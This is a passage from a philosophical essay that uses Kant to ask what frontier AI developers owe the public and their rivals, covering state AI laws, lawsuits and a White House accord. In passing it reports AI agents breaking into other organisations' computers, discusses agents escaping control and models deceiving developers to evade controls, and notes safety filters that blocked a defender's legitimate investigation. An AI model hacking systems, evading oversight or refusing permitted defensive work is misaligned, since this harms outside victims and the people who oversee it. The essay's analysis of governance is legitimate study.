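Northern's director has a better argument than self-interest. Suppose Southern's tunnel has a 10% chance of killing Clara if Northern withdraws. If Northern stays and digs quickly, it will probably reach the silver first and Southern will give up sooner, which reduces the danger from Southern to 4%. Northern's own tunnel adds a 3% chance of killing her. If the two dangers are independent, her total risk falls from 10% to about 7%. The director claims he is protecting her, much as Anthropic argues that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped.

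Kant's argument does not favour Northern, at least while Northern could make its own tunnel safer, although an argument that counted only Clara's chance of survival would. Ripstein points out that a private person may not force others into an arrangement because it benefits them, or because they would have agreed to it if asked. He makes the point about property and contracts, but it applies even more strongly to bodies. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Likewise, the director may not accept Northern's bargain on Clara's behalf, although Clara may accept it herself.

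He also relies on his own estimates of how fast Southern will dig, whether it will give up, and how safe his own tunnel is, and he profits if everyone believes them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The people exposed to that risk might weigh losing control against falling behind quite differently, especially if they live in neither of the competing countries.

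The forecast can also help bring about the danger it describes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds because they fear what their competitors will do. If every company reasons this way, each gives the others more cause for fear. Much of that pressure would disappear if they all rejected the excuse. The same is true of Northern and Southern. Southern's director may have abandoned timber because he expected Northern to. But this does not show that one firm acting alone could end the race, so it only partly answers the total-risk argument.

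*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the forecast itself. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) puts being first ahead of reducing risk and so raises the chance of catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Even perfect technical control over AI systems would leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a company can make the public safer by racing without safeguards. It is weaker against a company that stays at the frontier but keeps its safeguards, because it assumes that racing means giving safeguards a lower priority.

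Staying in the race also differs, in Kantian terms, from endangering people to win it. Northern may keep digging with enough timber, publish its designs for stronger supports, and offer to prop up Southern's tunnel. None of this requires Clara to accept an unreasonable danger from Northern. If the director is right that a careful firm does good by staying, he has a reason to stay careful, and his argument doesn't justify giving up the care that was supposed to make his presence valuable.

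The hardest case is one where Northern cannot make its tunnel any safer, has no time to ask Clara, and would save her life by digging. On the strict view, it must withdraw, even though this makes Clara more likely to die. Many people would find this too rigid, and Steigleder's principle may allow Northern to dig, since a large reduction in someone's own danger looks like a sufficient reason to expose her to a smaller one. The exception would be narrow for AI developers, though, because they have had years to consult the public and its governments, and the people who would gain from a risky system are not always the people it would endanger.

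### Which safeguards survive a rival's defection

On this view, a developer must ask how its own conduct would affect outsiders if it went without a particular measure. A rival's decision to drop that measure matters only if it changes how the developer's own conduct would affect them.

| Measure | Does a rival's defection end the duty? |
|---|---|
| Containing and monitoring agents in dangerous tests | No. Escaped agents can injure people who have no connection to either company |
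| Preventing a model from helping to make weapons of mass killing | No, unless the rival has made the same help so widely available that refusing it protects nobody |
| Securing a dangerous model against theft | No. If adequate security is impossible, the developer may have to leave the model unbuilt |
| Warning people whom a failure has put in danger | No. They need the warning whatever other companies do |
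| Delaying a safe model so that competitors can keep up | There was no such duty to begin with |
| Giving up revenue or a technical lead | There was no such duty, though a necessary safeguard may have this effect |

The exception for widely available help is easy to abuse. OpenAI's policy of sometimes lowering its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous system fits the exception only if keeping the safeguards would make people no safer. A second source of dangerous help usually makes a difference, because it may be cheaper, more reliable or easier to reach. A developer cannot invoke the exception merely because the competitor has gained customers.

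The public also does not have a right to every measure that a company labels a safeguard. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. A filter that blocks the victim's investigation can leave people less safe, so a developer may owe them a filter that makes this distinction rather than a stricter one.

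Pace is harder to classify. If a model is safe, its developer does not have to release it slowly, and the public cannot demand a delay merely to preserve a balance between companies. But when a developer needs six more months to find out whether a system will escape its control, waiting is part of the care it owes the public. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after the break-in "at the cost of research velocity", and its statement did not make them conditional on other companies slowing down. If AI systems began to improve themselves faster than a developer could check them, that developer would owe the public a slower pace even if its closest rival refused to slow down.

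## The case that developers already live under public law

Unlike Anna and Bruno, who have no legislature, court or police above them, OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and answer to a city, a state and a federal government. If OpenAI's agents break into another company's computers, the victim can sue and a prosecutor can bring charges. If a supplier fails to deliver computing capacity that Anthropic has paid for, a court can make the supplier pay. On this view, Kant's permission never applied to these companies, because he gave it to people who have no common judge. Like anyone in a lawful condition, they must obey the law, take care not to injure others, and seek better laws by lawful means.

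Developers can live under public law even if no law tells them when to pause, because a gap in regulation is not a state of nature. Suppose Anna and Bruno's district acquires a legislature and a court, but the legislature passes no law about scarecrows. Anna puts one up, and it frightens Bruno's horses. If Bruno sues, the court may find that Anna has broken a general rule against endangering her neighbours, or that she was free to put the scarecrow there. Either ruling settles the matter for both of them. They now have what they lacked in the state of nature, someone entitled to give a ruling, even on subjects that no statute mentions.

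Bad laws do not exempt a developer either. Geismann (1996) notes in *World Peace* that, for Kant, a condition of public right is not automatically one of public justice. Kant expected citizens to tolerate that difference while they worked to reduce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that they may rebel but allowed them to air their grievances in public and try to persuade the sovereign to change the law.

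If this is right, an American developer still has no duty to its American rivals to pause, but for a different reason. Lawmakers could require every developer in the country to pause and have chosen not to, so each is free to continue. If they did impose a limit, a developer would have to obey it even if it suspected a rival of cheating, though it could report the rival.

### What the statutes require

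California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

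Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

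The developer writes the framework itself and must then comply with it. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including outside assessment and the security of unreleased models, but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. It is as if Anna drafted her own rule about the boundary and the constable held her to it. This gives Bruno more assurance than a bare promise would, but Anna may redraft the rule. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so a rival might learn of it a month late.

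Under the Act, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a library book. Developers cannot claim this exception on the grounds that rivals do the same, because a rival's foundation model is not such a source.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can enforce it. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department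 of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must pay a share of that office's costs. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

The European Union's AI Act imposes stronger substantive requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act requires these providers to mitigate risk, not just to follow their own plans for doing so, and the Commission can therefore judge a plan inadequate.

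| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The state's Attorney General, and the new office for missing disclosures | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with the Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

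The American penalties are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York had originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement in New York faces a further $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a trillion-dollar company.

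Both American statutes provide that their duties add to those under other law and do not replace them. This supports the view that a gap in a statute does not leave developers in a state of nature, because they cannot infer that they may do whatever SB 53 leaves out. California's legislature also found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". It did not make due care a separate duty with its own penalty, so that duty has to come from the general law of negligence and nuisance.

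### Courts and officials at work

California is testing that general law against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of deceiving the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

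OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is a version of the appeal to rivals, and a court can now decide how much weight to give it. Courts may treat common practice in an industry as evidence of what is reasonable, but a factory sued over its smoke cannot defend itself merely by showing that other factories also emit smoke.

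SB 53's reporting rules might not have covered the break-in. An incident usually counts as critical only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, and neither appears to have happened at Hugging Face. An incident also counts if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if this happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Nuisance law has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. If Bonta wins, a general law will have covered conduct that SB 53 may have missed. If he loses, a court, rather than OpenAI itself, will have decided that OpenAI was free to act as it did.

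Derek Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. In Kantian terms, that would be a different kind of wrong from the break-in, because a company that keeps facts from a court or regulator weakens the authority that is supposed to judge between it and others. Such a company has little ground to complain later that nobody has given it clear rules.

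The European case is at an earlier stage. By October the AI Office was looking into attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first real test of the rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers this conduct. Some argue that its research exemption includes tests a company runs before release. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and might open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Until the Commission decides what the exemption covers, a developer cannot be sure that European law applies to the stage at which the break-in occurred.

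The US federal government has acted faster, with less law to guide it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

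Those weeks in June are stronger evidence that a government can stop a frontier developer than that developers live in a lawful condition. The Commerce Department relied on existing legal powers, but a developer also needs to know in advance what would lead officials to use them and whether they would treat its rivals the same way. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework. If a constable orders Anna off her field for three weeks without stating any rule that would also apply to Bruno, both farmers learn that the constable is strong, but neither learns what the other must do.

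### Lawlessness by degrees

People can share a legal order in some matters and lack one in others. Kant relies on this idea in the conclusion of the Doctrine of Right, where he describes people who live under law inside their states while the states remain lawless toward one another. A French farmer and a Prussian one were therefore in both conditions at once. Kant adds in section 52 that even rights inside a state stay provisional to some extent until it becomes a true republic. People may therefore leave the state of nature in stages, and founding a court may not complete the process.

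Kant's discussion of duelling (in the remarks after section 49) describes a situation close to the developers'. In his day, an officer who ignored an insult lost the respect of his fellow officers, and no court could restore it. Kant thought that if the officer killed his opponent in a duel, the two men had been in a state of nature in that matter, so the sovereign could not execute the survivor as a murderer. He blamed the law for being "barbarous and incomplete", but insisted that the killing was still punishable.

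A developer that races because it would otherwise fall behind its peers faces similar pressure, and public institutions may be partly to blame for it. But on Kant's account, their failure only reduces the officer's punishment and doesn't give him a right to kill. Kant also mentions that both duellists consented to fight. Clara, whose house stands over the tunnels, hasn't consented to anything, so a firm that endangers her has a weaker excuse than the officer.

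The idea of degrees needs a limit, or any company could claim to be in a state of nature on any matter the law didn't address. The scarecrow suggests one. Two parties lack a legal order in some matter if no authority is entitled to decide it for both of them. If such an authority exists but hasn't yet decided, they are in a lawful condition with an unsettled question. With this distinction, we can ask which of Ripstein's three defects, in lawmaking, judgment and enforcement, still affect frontier AI.

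American developers mainly lack a common rule on how much risk is acceptable or how fast they may go. They have a legislature that could make one, and they have courts, though a judge who must apply "due care" to a new technology has little guidance. Enforcement exists but is slow and uneven. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the Commerce Department removed two models from the market without waiting for a trial. It is also unclear whether the states or the federal government will make the rules. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to take control of AI regulation away from the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, but SB 53 does not apply where valid federal law preempts it.

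These are serious faults in a legal order, but OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Anna and Bruno, still have a common judge. Neither company may treat the other as if they had none.

EU law also binds some developers based under different governments. An American company and a Chinese one that both offer models in Paris must follow the same European rules there, and the Commission can fine either of them. But each can leave that market and keep training at home, so the Commission could make European customers safer without being able to stop the race. Kant's argument concerns a common limit on development itself, and all three defects remain there between a developer in California and one in Beijing. No legislature can set that limit for both, no court can judge whether they have kept to it, and nobody can enforce a ruling against both.

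### Kant on states without a common law

Kant meant the state of nature as a literal description of relations between states, not a metaphor or thought experiment. In sections 53 to 61 of the Doctrine of Right, he describes states as living beside one another like lawless individuals. They are in a condition of war even when they are not fighting, because each judges its own case and the stronger prevails. As with individuals, he calls the condition itself wrong and requires neighbours to leave it.

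Kant gives states in this condition alarming permissions. Under section 56, a state may respond to a neighbour's preparations for war before it is attacked, and even to a formidable growth in the neighbour's power through new territory. But he also limits how states may fight. Section 57 forbids assassins, poisoners and agents who spread false news, because such methods would destroy the trust that a later peace requires. He describes an "unjust enemy" in section 60 as a state whose words or deeds reveal a principle that would make peace impossible if everyone followed it. His example is breaking public treaties, which he regards as a threat to the freedom of all states.

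According to section 61, everything that states acquire or keep through war remains provisional until they form a universal union. Kant doubts that anyone could govern a union of that size, so he calls perpetual peace unachievable, though states can keep approaching it and have a duty to do so. For the present, he proposes a permanent congress that any neighbouring state may join and that its members may dissolve. His example is the assembly at The Hague earlier in the eighteenth century, where ministers of European courts brought their complaints about one another. He contrasts such a congress with the United States, whose constitution its members cannot simply dissolve.

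In the second definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant writes that the right of nations must rest on a federation of free states. According to reason, he argues, states can leave lawlessness only by giving up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and accepting binding public laws in a growing state of states. But because states do not want this, he thinks only a "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding league, can hold back war, and even then war could break out at any time.

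Readers have long disagreed about what this passage requires. Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* describes the standard view that Kant rejected a world federation and settled for a voluntary league. Jürgen Habermas thought this inconsistent and argued that Kant's own principles call for a federation with power to coerce its members. John Rawls relied on Kant's supposed rejection to set aside the idea of world government.

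Kleingeld argues that Kant wanted a voluntary league now and a state of states as the ideal. On her reading, states differ from individuals because their citizens already have public law at home. When Anna forces Bruno into a lawful condition, she creates law where there was none. If powerful states forced a weaker one into their federation, they might destroy the law its people had already made. Even if they improved that law, they would override the people's right to govern themselves. Kant defended a coercive federation in the 1780s, but Kleingeld thinks he gave up that view once he saw this difference.

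Other scholars think Kant favored one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think he settled on a state of states as the only way to enforce right worldwide, while Luigi Caranti thinks he preferred the league. It also cites Kant's remark in the Doctrine of Right that states may go to war to bring about a more lawful condition, which suggests that they may force others to join. That remark fits poorly with Kleingeld's reading, but her reading best explains the passage about the negative surrogate, since a surrogate stands in for something one still wants. It also explains why Kant says in the same work that states have "outgrown" coercion by others seeking to impose a wider constitution on them.

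Critics have doubted since Kant's lifetime that a voluntary league would achieve anything. Friedrich Gentz wrote in 1800 that states would honour such a treaty only as long as none of them had both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld replies that a standing body for mediation can still settle some disputes that would otherwise lead to war. She may well be right, but Gentz's objection shows how far the league falls short of assurance in the sense of section 8. Kant still thinks states must join one. Lack of assurance therefore does not excuse a government from joining, because the league is meant for states that lack it.

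### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has assurance from the other in Kant's sense, so by the argument of section 42, neither owes the other one-sided restraint as a matter of right. American politicians rely on this point when they reject a moratorium because China would continue, and so does Amodei when he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

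Kant holds that a neighbour's growing power can count as a threat. He mentions only growth in territory, but if the claim extends to AI, two rival governments may each see the other's lead as a threat. A country that races ahead to make itself safe then gives its rival a reason to race harder, or to do something worse. For Kant, this is a reason to leave the state of nature, which makes such fears reasonable, and two governments that both intend to stay in it commit a formal wrong.

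Neither government could fulfil its duty by winning the competition, either. If the United States gained enough of a lead to dictate terms to China, even good terms would, on Kleingeld's reading, be a law that one people imposed on another. Kant feared one dominant state absorbing all the others, which he thought would end in "soulless despotism". The same objection applies to a Chinese victory. A lead might persuade the other side to negotiate, but only joint rules would bind both governments as equals.

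Each government can begin without the other's guarantee. It can propose a standing body to investigate incidents and hear complaints, offer to hold its own companies to the limits it asks of foreign ones, and avoid acts that would make any later agreement impossible to trust. Sabotaging the other country's AI safety work would be such an act, analogous to the methods that section 57 forbids. Neither country has to stop training models before the other does, but neither may wait for assurance while refusing to discuss the institutions that might provide it.

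### Whether a firm can shelter behind its government

An American developer competing with a Chinese one acts as a subject of American law, not as a state. The American government has the authority to decide what the United States owes China. A developer has no authority to conduct its own foreign policy and cannot bind a foreign government to a treaty. The duty to leave the international state of nature therefore falls mainly on governments. The developer's part is to obey whatever rules its government agrees to, tell officials the truth about what its systems can do, and not obstruct an agreement.

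Within its own country, a developer's duty to enter a lawful condition has largely become a duty to maintain one. The developer must comply with SB 53 and exercise the care that the general law requires, whatever its rivals do. It may campaign for better rules or against bad ones, but Kant leaves lawmaking to the sovereign, so failing to campaign does not in itself breach the duty to leave the state of nature. Misleading a legislature comes closer to breaching it. The developer's duty is less demanding than the one Anna has before any court exists, because lawmakers can act without waiting for the companies to agree.

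A developer might accept all this and still say that Congress has imposed no limit on its models because the United States has no assurance from China. That may be true, and it explains why the developer breaks no federal cap when it trains a larger model. But the government's reason concerns what the United States owes China, not what the developer owes Clara. Congress has not ordered any company to test dangerous agents in a weak enclosure, so a company that does so has made its own choice. The lack of assurance between the two governments also does not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a common government and could both obey a limit tomorrow.

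A developer would no longer be acting on its own judgment alone if the government ordered it to go ahead without a safeguard, for example to finish a military system before China did. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant requires citizens to obey only in whatever does not conflict with "inner morality", a phrase he never explains. If that phrase means anything, it should let a company refuse to endanger large numbers of innocent people, provided it does so openly and accepts the legal consequences.

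People abroad have the most reason to be dissatisfied with the answer that developers already live under public law. If an American company's AI agents disable a hospital in Nairobi, the patients will have had no representative in the legislature that passed SB 53. They might sue in an American court, but they would be relying on a law made in other people's name. Kant's cosmopolitan right offers them little, since it covers hospitality to visitors and attempts at trade. Their innate right to bodily security does not depend on their citizenship, so the developer owes them the same care as people in California, but no authority common to them and the developer has yet settled how much care that is.

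## What could give rival developers assurance

By Kant's standard in section 8, only a collective will that binds everyone and has power behind it can provide assurance. A developer lacks assurance as long as its rivals remain free to change their minds, however reliable they seem.

The developers might form an association to limit that freedom. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein discusses voluntary societies whose members accept common rules and even a procedure for settling disputes. Any member can withdraw when its aims change. Members may believe they are morally bound, think it prudent to comply, or fear the consequences if they don't. Ripstein argues that none of this gives the rules authority, because nobody has a general entitlement to compel the members to accept them. If Anna and Bruno start a farmers' club with a rulebook and an arbitrator, Bruno can resign as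 soon as the arbitrator rules against him.

### From pledges to enforceable law

An arrangement that falls short of Kant's standard may still provide part of what a public authority would: a common rule, an outsider to judge whether the parties have kept it, or someone with the power to enforce it. The table ranks five devices on this basis, from weakest to strongest.

| Device | Common rule? | Outside judge? | Power to enforce? |
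|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's pledge | No | No | No |
| Mutual conditional promises | Yes, if the promises match | No | No |
| Outside inspection of those promises | Yes, if the promises match | In part, since inspectors can establish the facts | No |
| Treaty between governments | Yes | Sometimes | Each government can enforce it against its own companies, but nobody can enforce it against the governments |
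| Enforceable law | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the lawmaker's territory |

Appeals for voluntary restraint have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter calling on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

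Conditional promises, such as those in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, at least address that worry. But if two developers each wait for strong evidence that the other is being careful, neither may start being careful. Inspection can provide that evidence, but an inspector who finds a breach can only report it.

A treaty would do more, because it could lead each government to pass a law binding its own companies. An American developer would then have assurance about its American rivals, but less about its Chinese ones, since China could withdraw from the treaty or stop enforcing it.

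Unlike Anna and Bruno, companies that share a court could also, in principle, turn their promises into a contract. If OpenAI and Anthropic did this, a judge could order whichever of them broke the contract to pay damages. This would give each company real assurance about the other, but it would bind nobody else. American law might not allow such a contract, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

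### When restraint pays

To see how much enforcement would change a developer's incentives, suppose two developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 | 2 |

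A developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back.

Now suppose a regulator fines developers that race. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a fine of 5 with a 30% chance of detection gives 1.5. After subtracting this penalty, a developer that races gets 3.5 if its rival holds back and 0.5 if its rival also races.

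Once the expected penalty for racing exceeds 1, a developer does better to restrain itself if its rival does too, because racing alone now brings less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. Once the penalty exceeds 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does, because if both race, each gets less than the 0 it would get by restraining itself while the other races.

Between the thresholds, the developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to restrain itself. Call this probability *q*. With an expected penalty of 1.5, restraint brings 4*q* on average, while racing brings 3.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 0.5, so restraint is better when *q* is greater than one half. More generally, *q* must exceed 2 minus the expected penalty. The developer must therefore be more than 80% confident that the rival will restrain itself if the penalty is 1.2, but only more than 10% confident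 if it is 1.9.

In this middle range, whether two developers both hold back or both race under the same law depends on whether they trust each other. Inspections and public commitments could lead both to hold back by changing what each expects the other to do. If the penalty is below 1, these measures can't help, because a developer that knew for certain its rival had stopped would still gain by racing, since it would get more than 4.

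This last result depends on the assumption that racing alone is the best outcome for a developer. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so suggests that it might prefer a shared pause to racing alone. If racing alone were worth only 3, restraint would be the better choice even without a penalty, as long as the developer was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. Inspection might then be enough to solve the strategic problem. But a developer can't take its rival's word that it has these preferences, because a rival that planned to race would also have reason to claim them.

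### Why Kant's argument does not rest on payoffs

A penalty can change the payoffs without giving anyone assurance in Kant's sense. Suppose each developer hires hackers to wreck the other's computers if the other races. If the expected damage is 2.5, both will hold back. But like Anna's guard dog, the hackers give neither developer a right to the other's restraint, and the arrangement will last only as long as the hackers' skill does.

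Conversely, a law with an expected penalty of 1.5 might fail to deter a developer that distrusts its rival, but the rival could still have assurance in Ripstein's sense if a court would correct the breach.

This affects what the law should do to a developer that exceeds a common limit. If the developer pays a fine and keeps its lead, the rival that obeyed is still behind. Similarly, a court that fined Bruno for taking Anna's barley but let him keep it would do little for Anna. A court might instead order the developer to stop using the model, delete it or give up the profits, so that obeying the law no longer means losing the competition. In the example, a fine reduces the 5 that a developer gets by racing alone, while such an order could also raise the 0 that the law-abiding rival would otherwise get.

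Such remedies have limits. A court cannot make engineers forget what they learned from an illegal training run, and an order to delete a model that had escaped and killed people would not bring them back. Public authority over AI would therefore need to prevent some breaches rather than remedy them afterward.

### A model of promises backed by sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a middle course in which developers may choose whether to make a promise but face a penalty for breaking it. They modelled a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and, in the main example, moves one and a half times as fast. The two share the market's revenue in each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever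 finishes first wins a much larger prize. If the winner skipped precautions, it may lose everything in a disaster.

The researchers then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies do best. Without promises or penalties, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. At the speed in the main example, the model has three ranges:

- Below about 33%, developers skip precautions, and this gives them the highest combined payoff.
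- Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better together if they took precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.
- Above about 78%, taking precautions wins out without any intervention.

Han and colleagues next let the two developers promise each other to take precautions. The agreement took effect only if both joined, and a developer that refused could skip precautions without punishment. The punishment for breaking the agreement was a loss of speed, from 1.5 to 0.5 in the main case. In one version the other developer imposed the punishment and was slowed down too, while in the other an outside institution imposed it.

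When disaster was unlikely, the most common strategy was to refuse the promise and skip precautions. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it when the other side joined, punished cheats, and skipped precautions against anyone who refused. At higher risks, most took precautions without promising. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Punishment by an institution produced similar results, and the option to promise made developers considerably safer in the middle range.

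The researchers compared this with punishing everyone who skipped precautions, whether or not they had promised to take them. When punishment was effective and burdened the punisher little, this rule also discouraged risk-taking at low levels of risk, where it was beneficial in the model, a result they call over-regulation. They also conclude that voluntary commitments need some form of enforcement to be effective.

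This conclusion supports the ranking of devices, since promises do little in the model unless someone can punish a breach. The case against a blanket rule is much less convincing for frontier AI. The model's "social welfare" counts only what the developers gain and lose, so the only loss it counts from a disaster is the reckless winner's prize. By that measure, developers should skip precautions even at a 30% chance of disaster. If the payoffs included harm to Clara, whose house stands over the tunnels, skipping precautions would be beneficial in a smaller range of cases, perhaps almost none for a system that could kill thousands.

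Kant would also object to letting developers refuse the promise, because entering a lawful condition is a duty. If the other developer punishes a broken promise, it is enforcing its own claim by its own power, and courts are supposed to replace that kind of enforcement. Having an institution punish instead comes closer to Kant's standard, but the institution still has authority only over developers who volunteered.

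### Can anyone check?

In the model, someone notices whenever a developer cheats. In practice the chance of detection may be low, and it matters as much as the size of the fine. A regulator would have to catch 40% of violations to reach an expected penalty of 2 with a fine of 5, but only 10% with a fine of 20.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments could check compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips. It concluded that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A developer that defeated one method might still be caught by another. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not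 been seriously tested, and the researchers warned that such a system would need protections against abuse and the concentration of power.

These methods suit a rule about large training runs better than a rule about safety. Monitors could show that a company was still using 50,000 chips to train a model after it had promised to stop. They would have more trouble showing whether its safeguards were good enough, which requires judgement as well as measurement. A limit on computing power would also become less useful if researchers found ways to train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

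Rivals need a way to verify each other's compliance without exposing trade secrets. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to let Anthropic's engineers inspect its training code, but an independent inspector could examine the code and tell Anthropic only whether OpenAI had kept to the limit. Even perfect verification would give Anthropic no means of redress if OpenAI exceeded the limit, so verification can support an enforcing authority but cannot replace one.

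### The White House Accord

The main American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems; have an internal team check that the controls work; hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess those controls; and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

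The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

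A rival could therefore learn in January whether OpenAI has hired an auditor and published a roadmap. It would not necessarily learn what the auditor found, since the Accord has auditors report to the company's own board committee. It also would not learn whether OpenAI had met a common safety standard. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two companies could comply fully while accepting very different levels of risk.

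The Accord states no consequences for breach, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Members of Ripstein's voluntary societies may also feel morally bound, but they still lack a common authority. Unlike a constitution, the Accord creates no offices that can overrule its signatories, so each company judges its own case.

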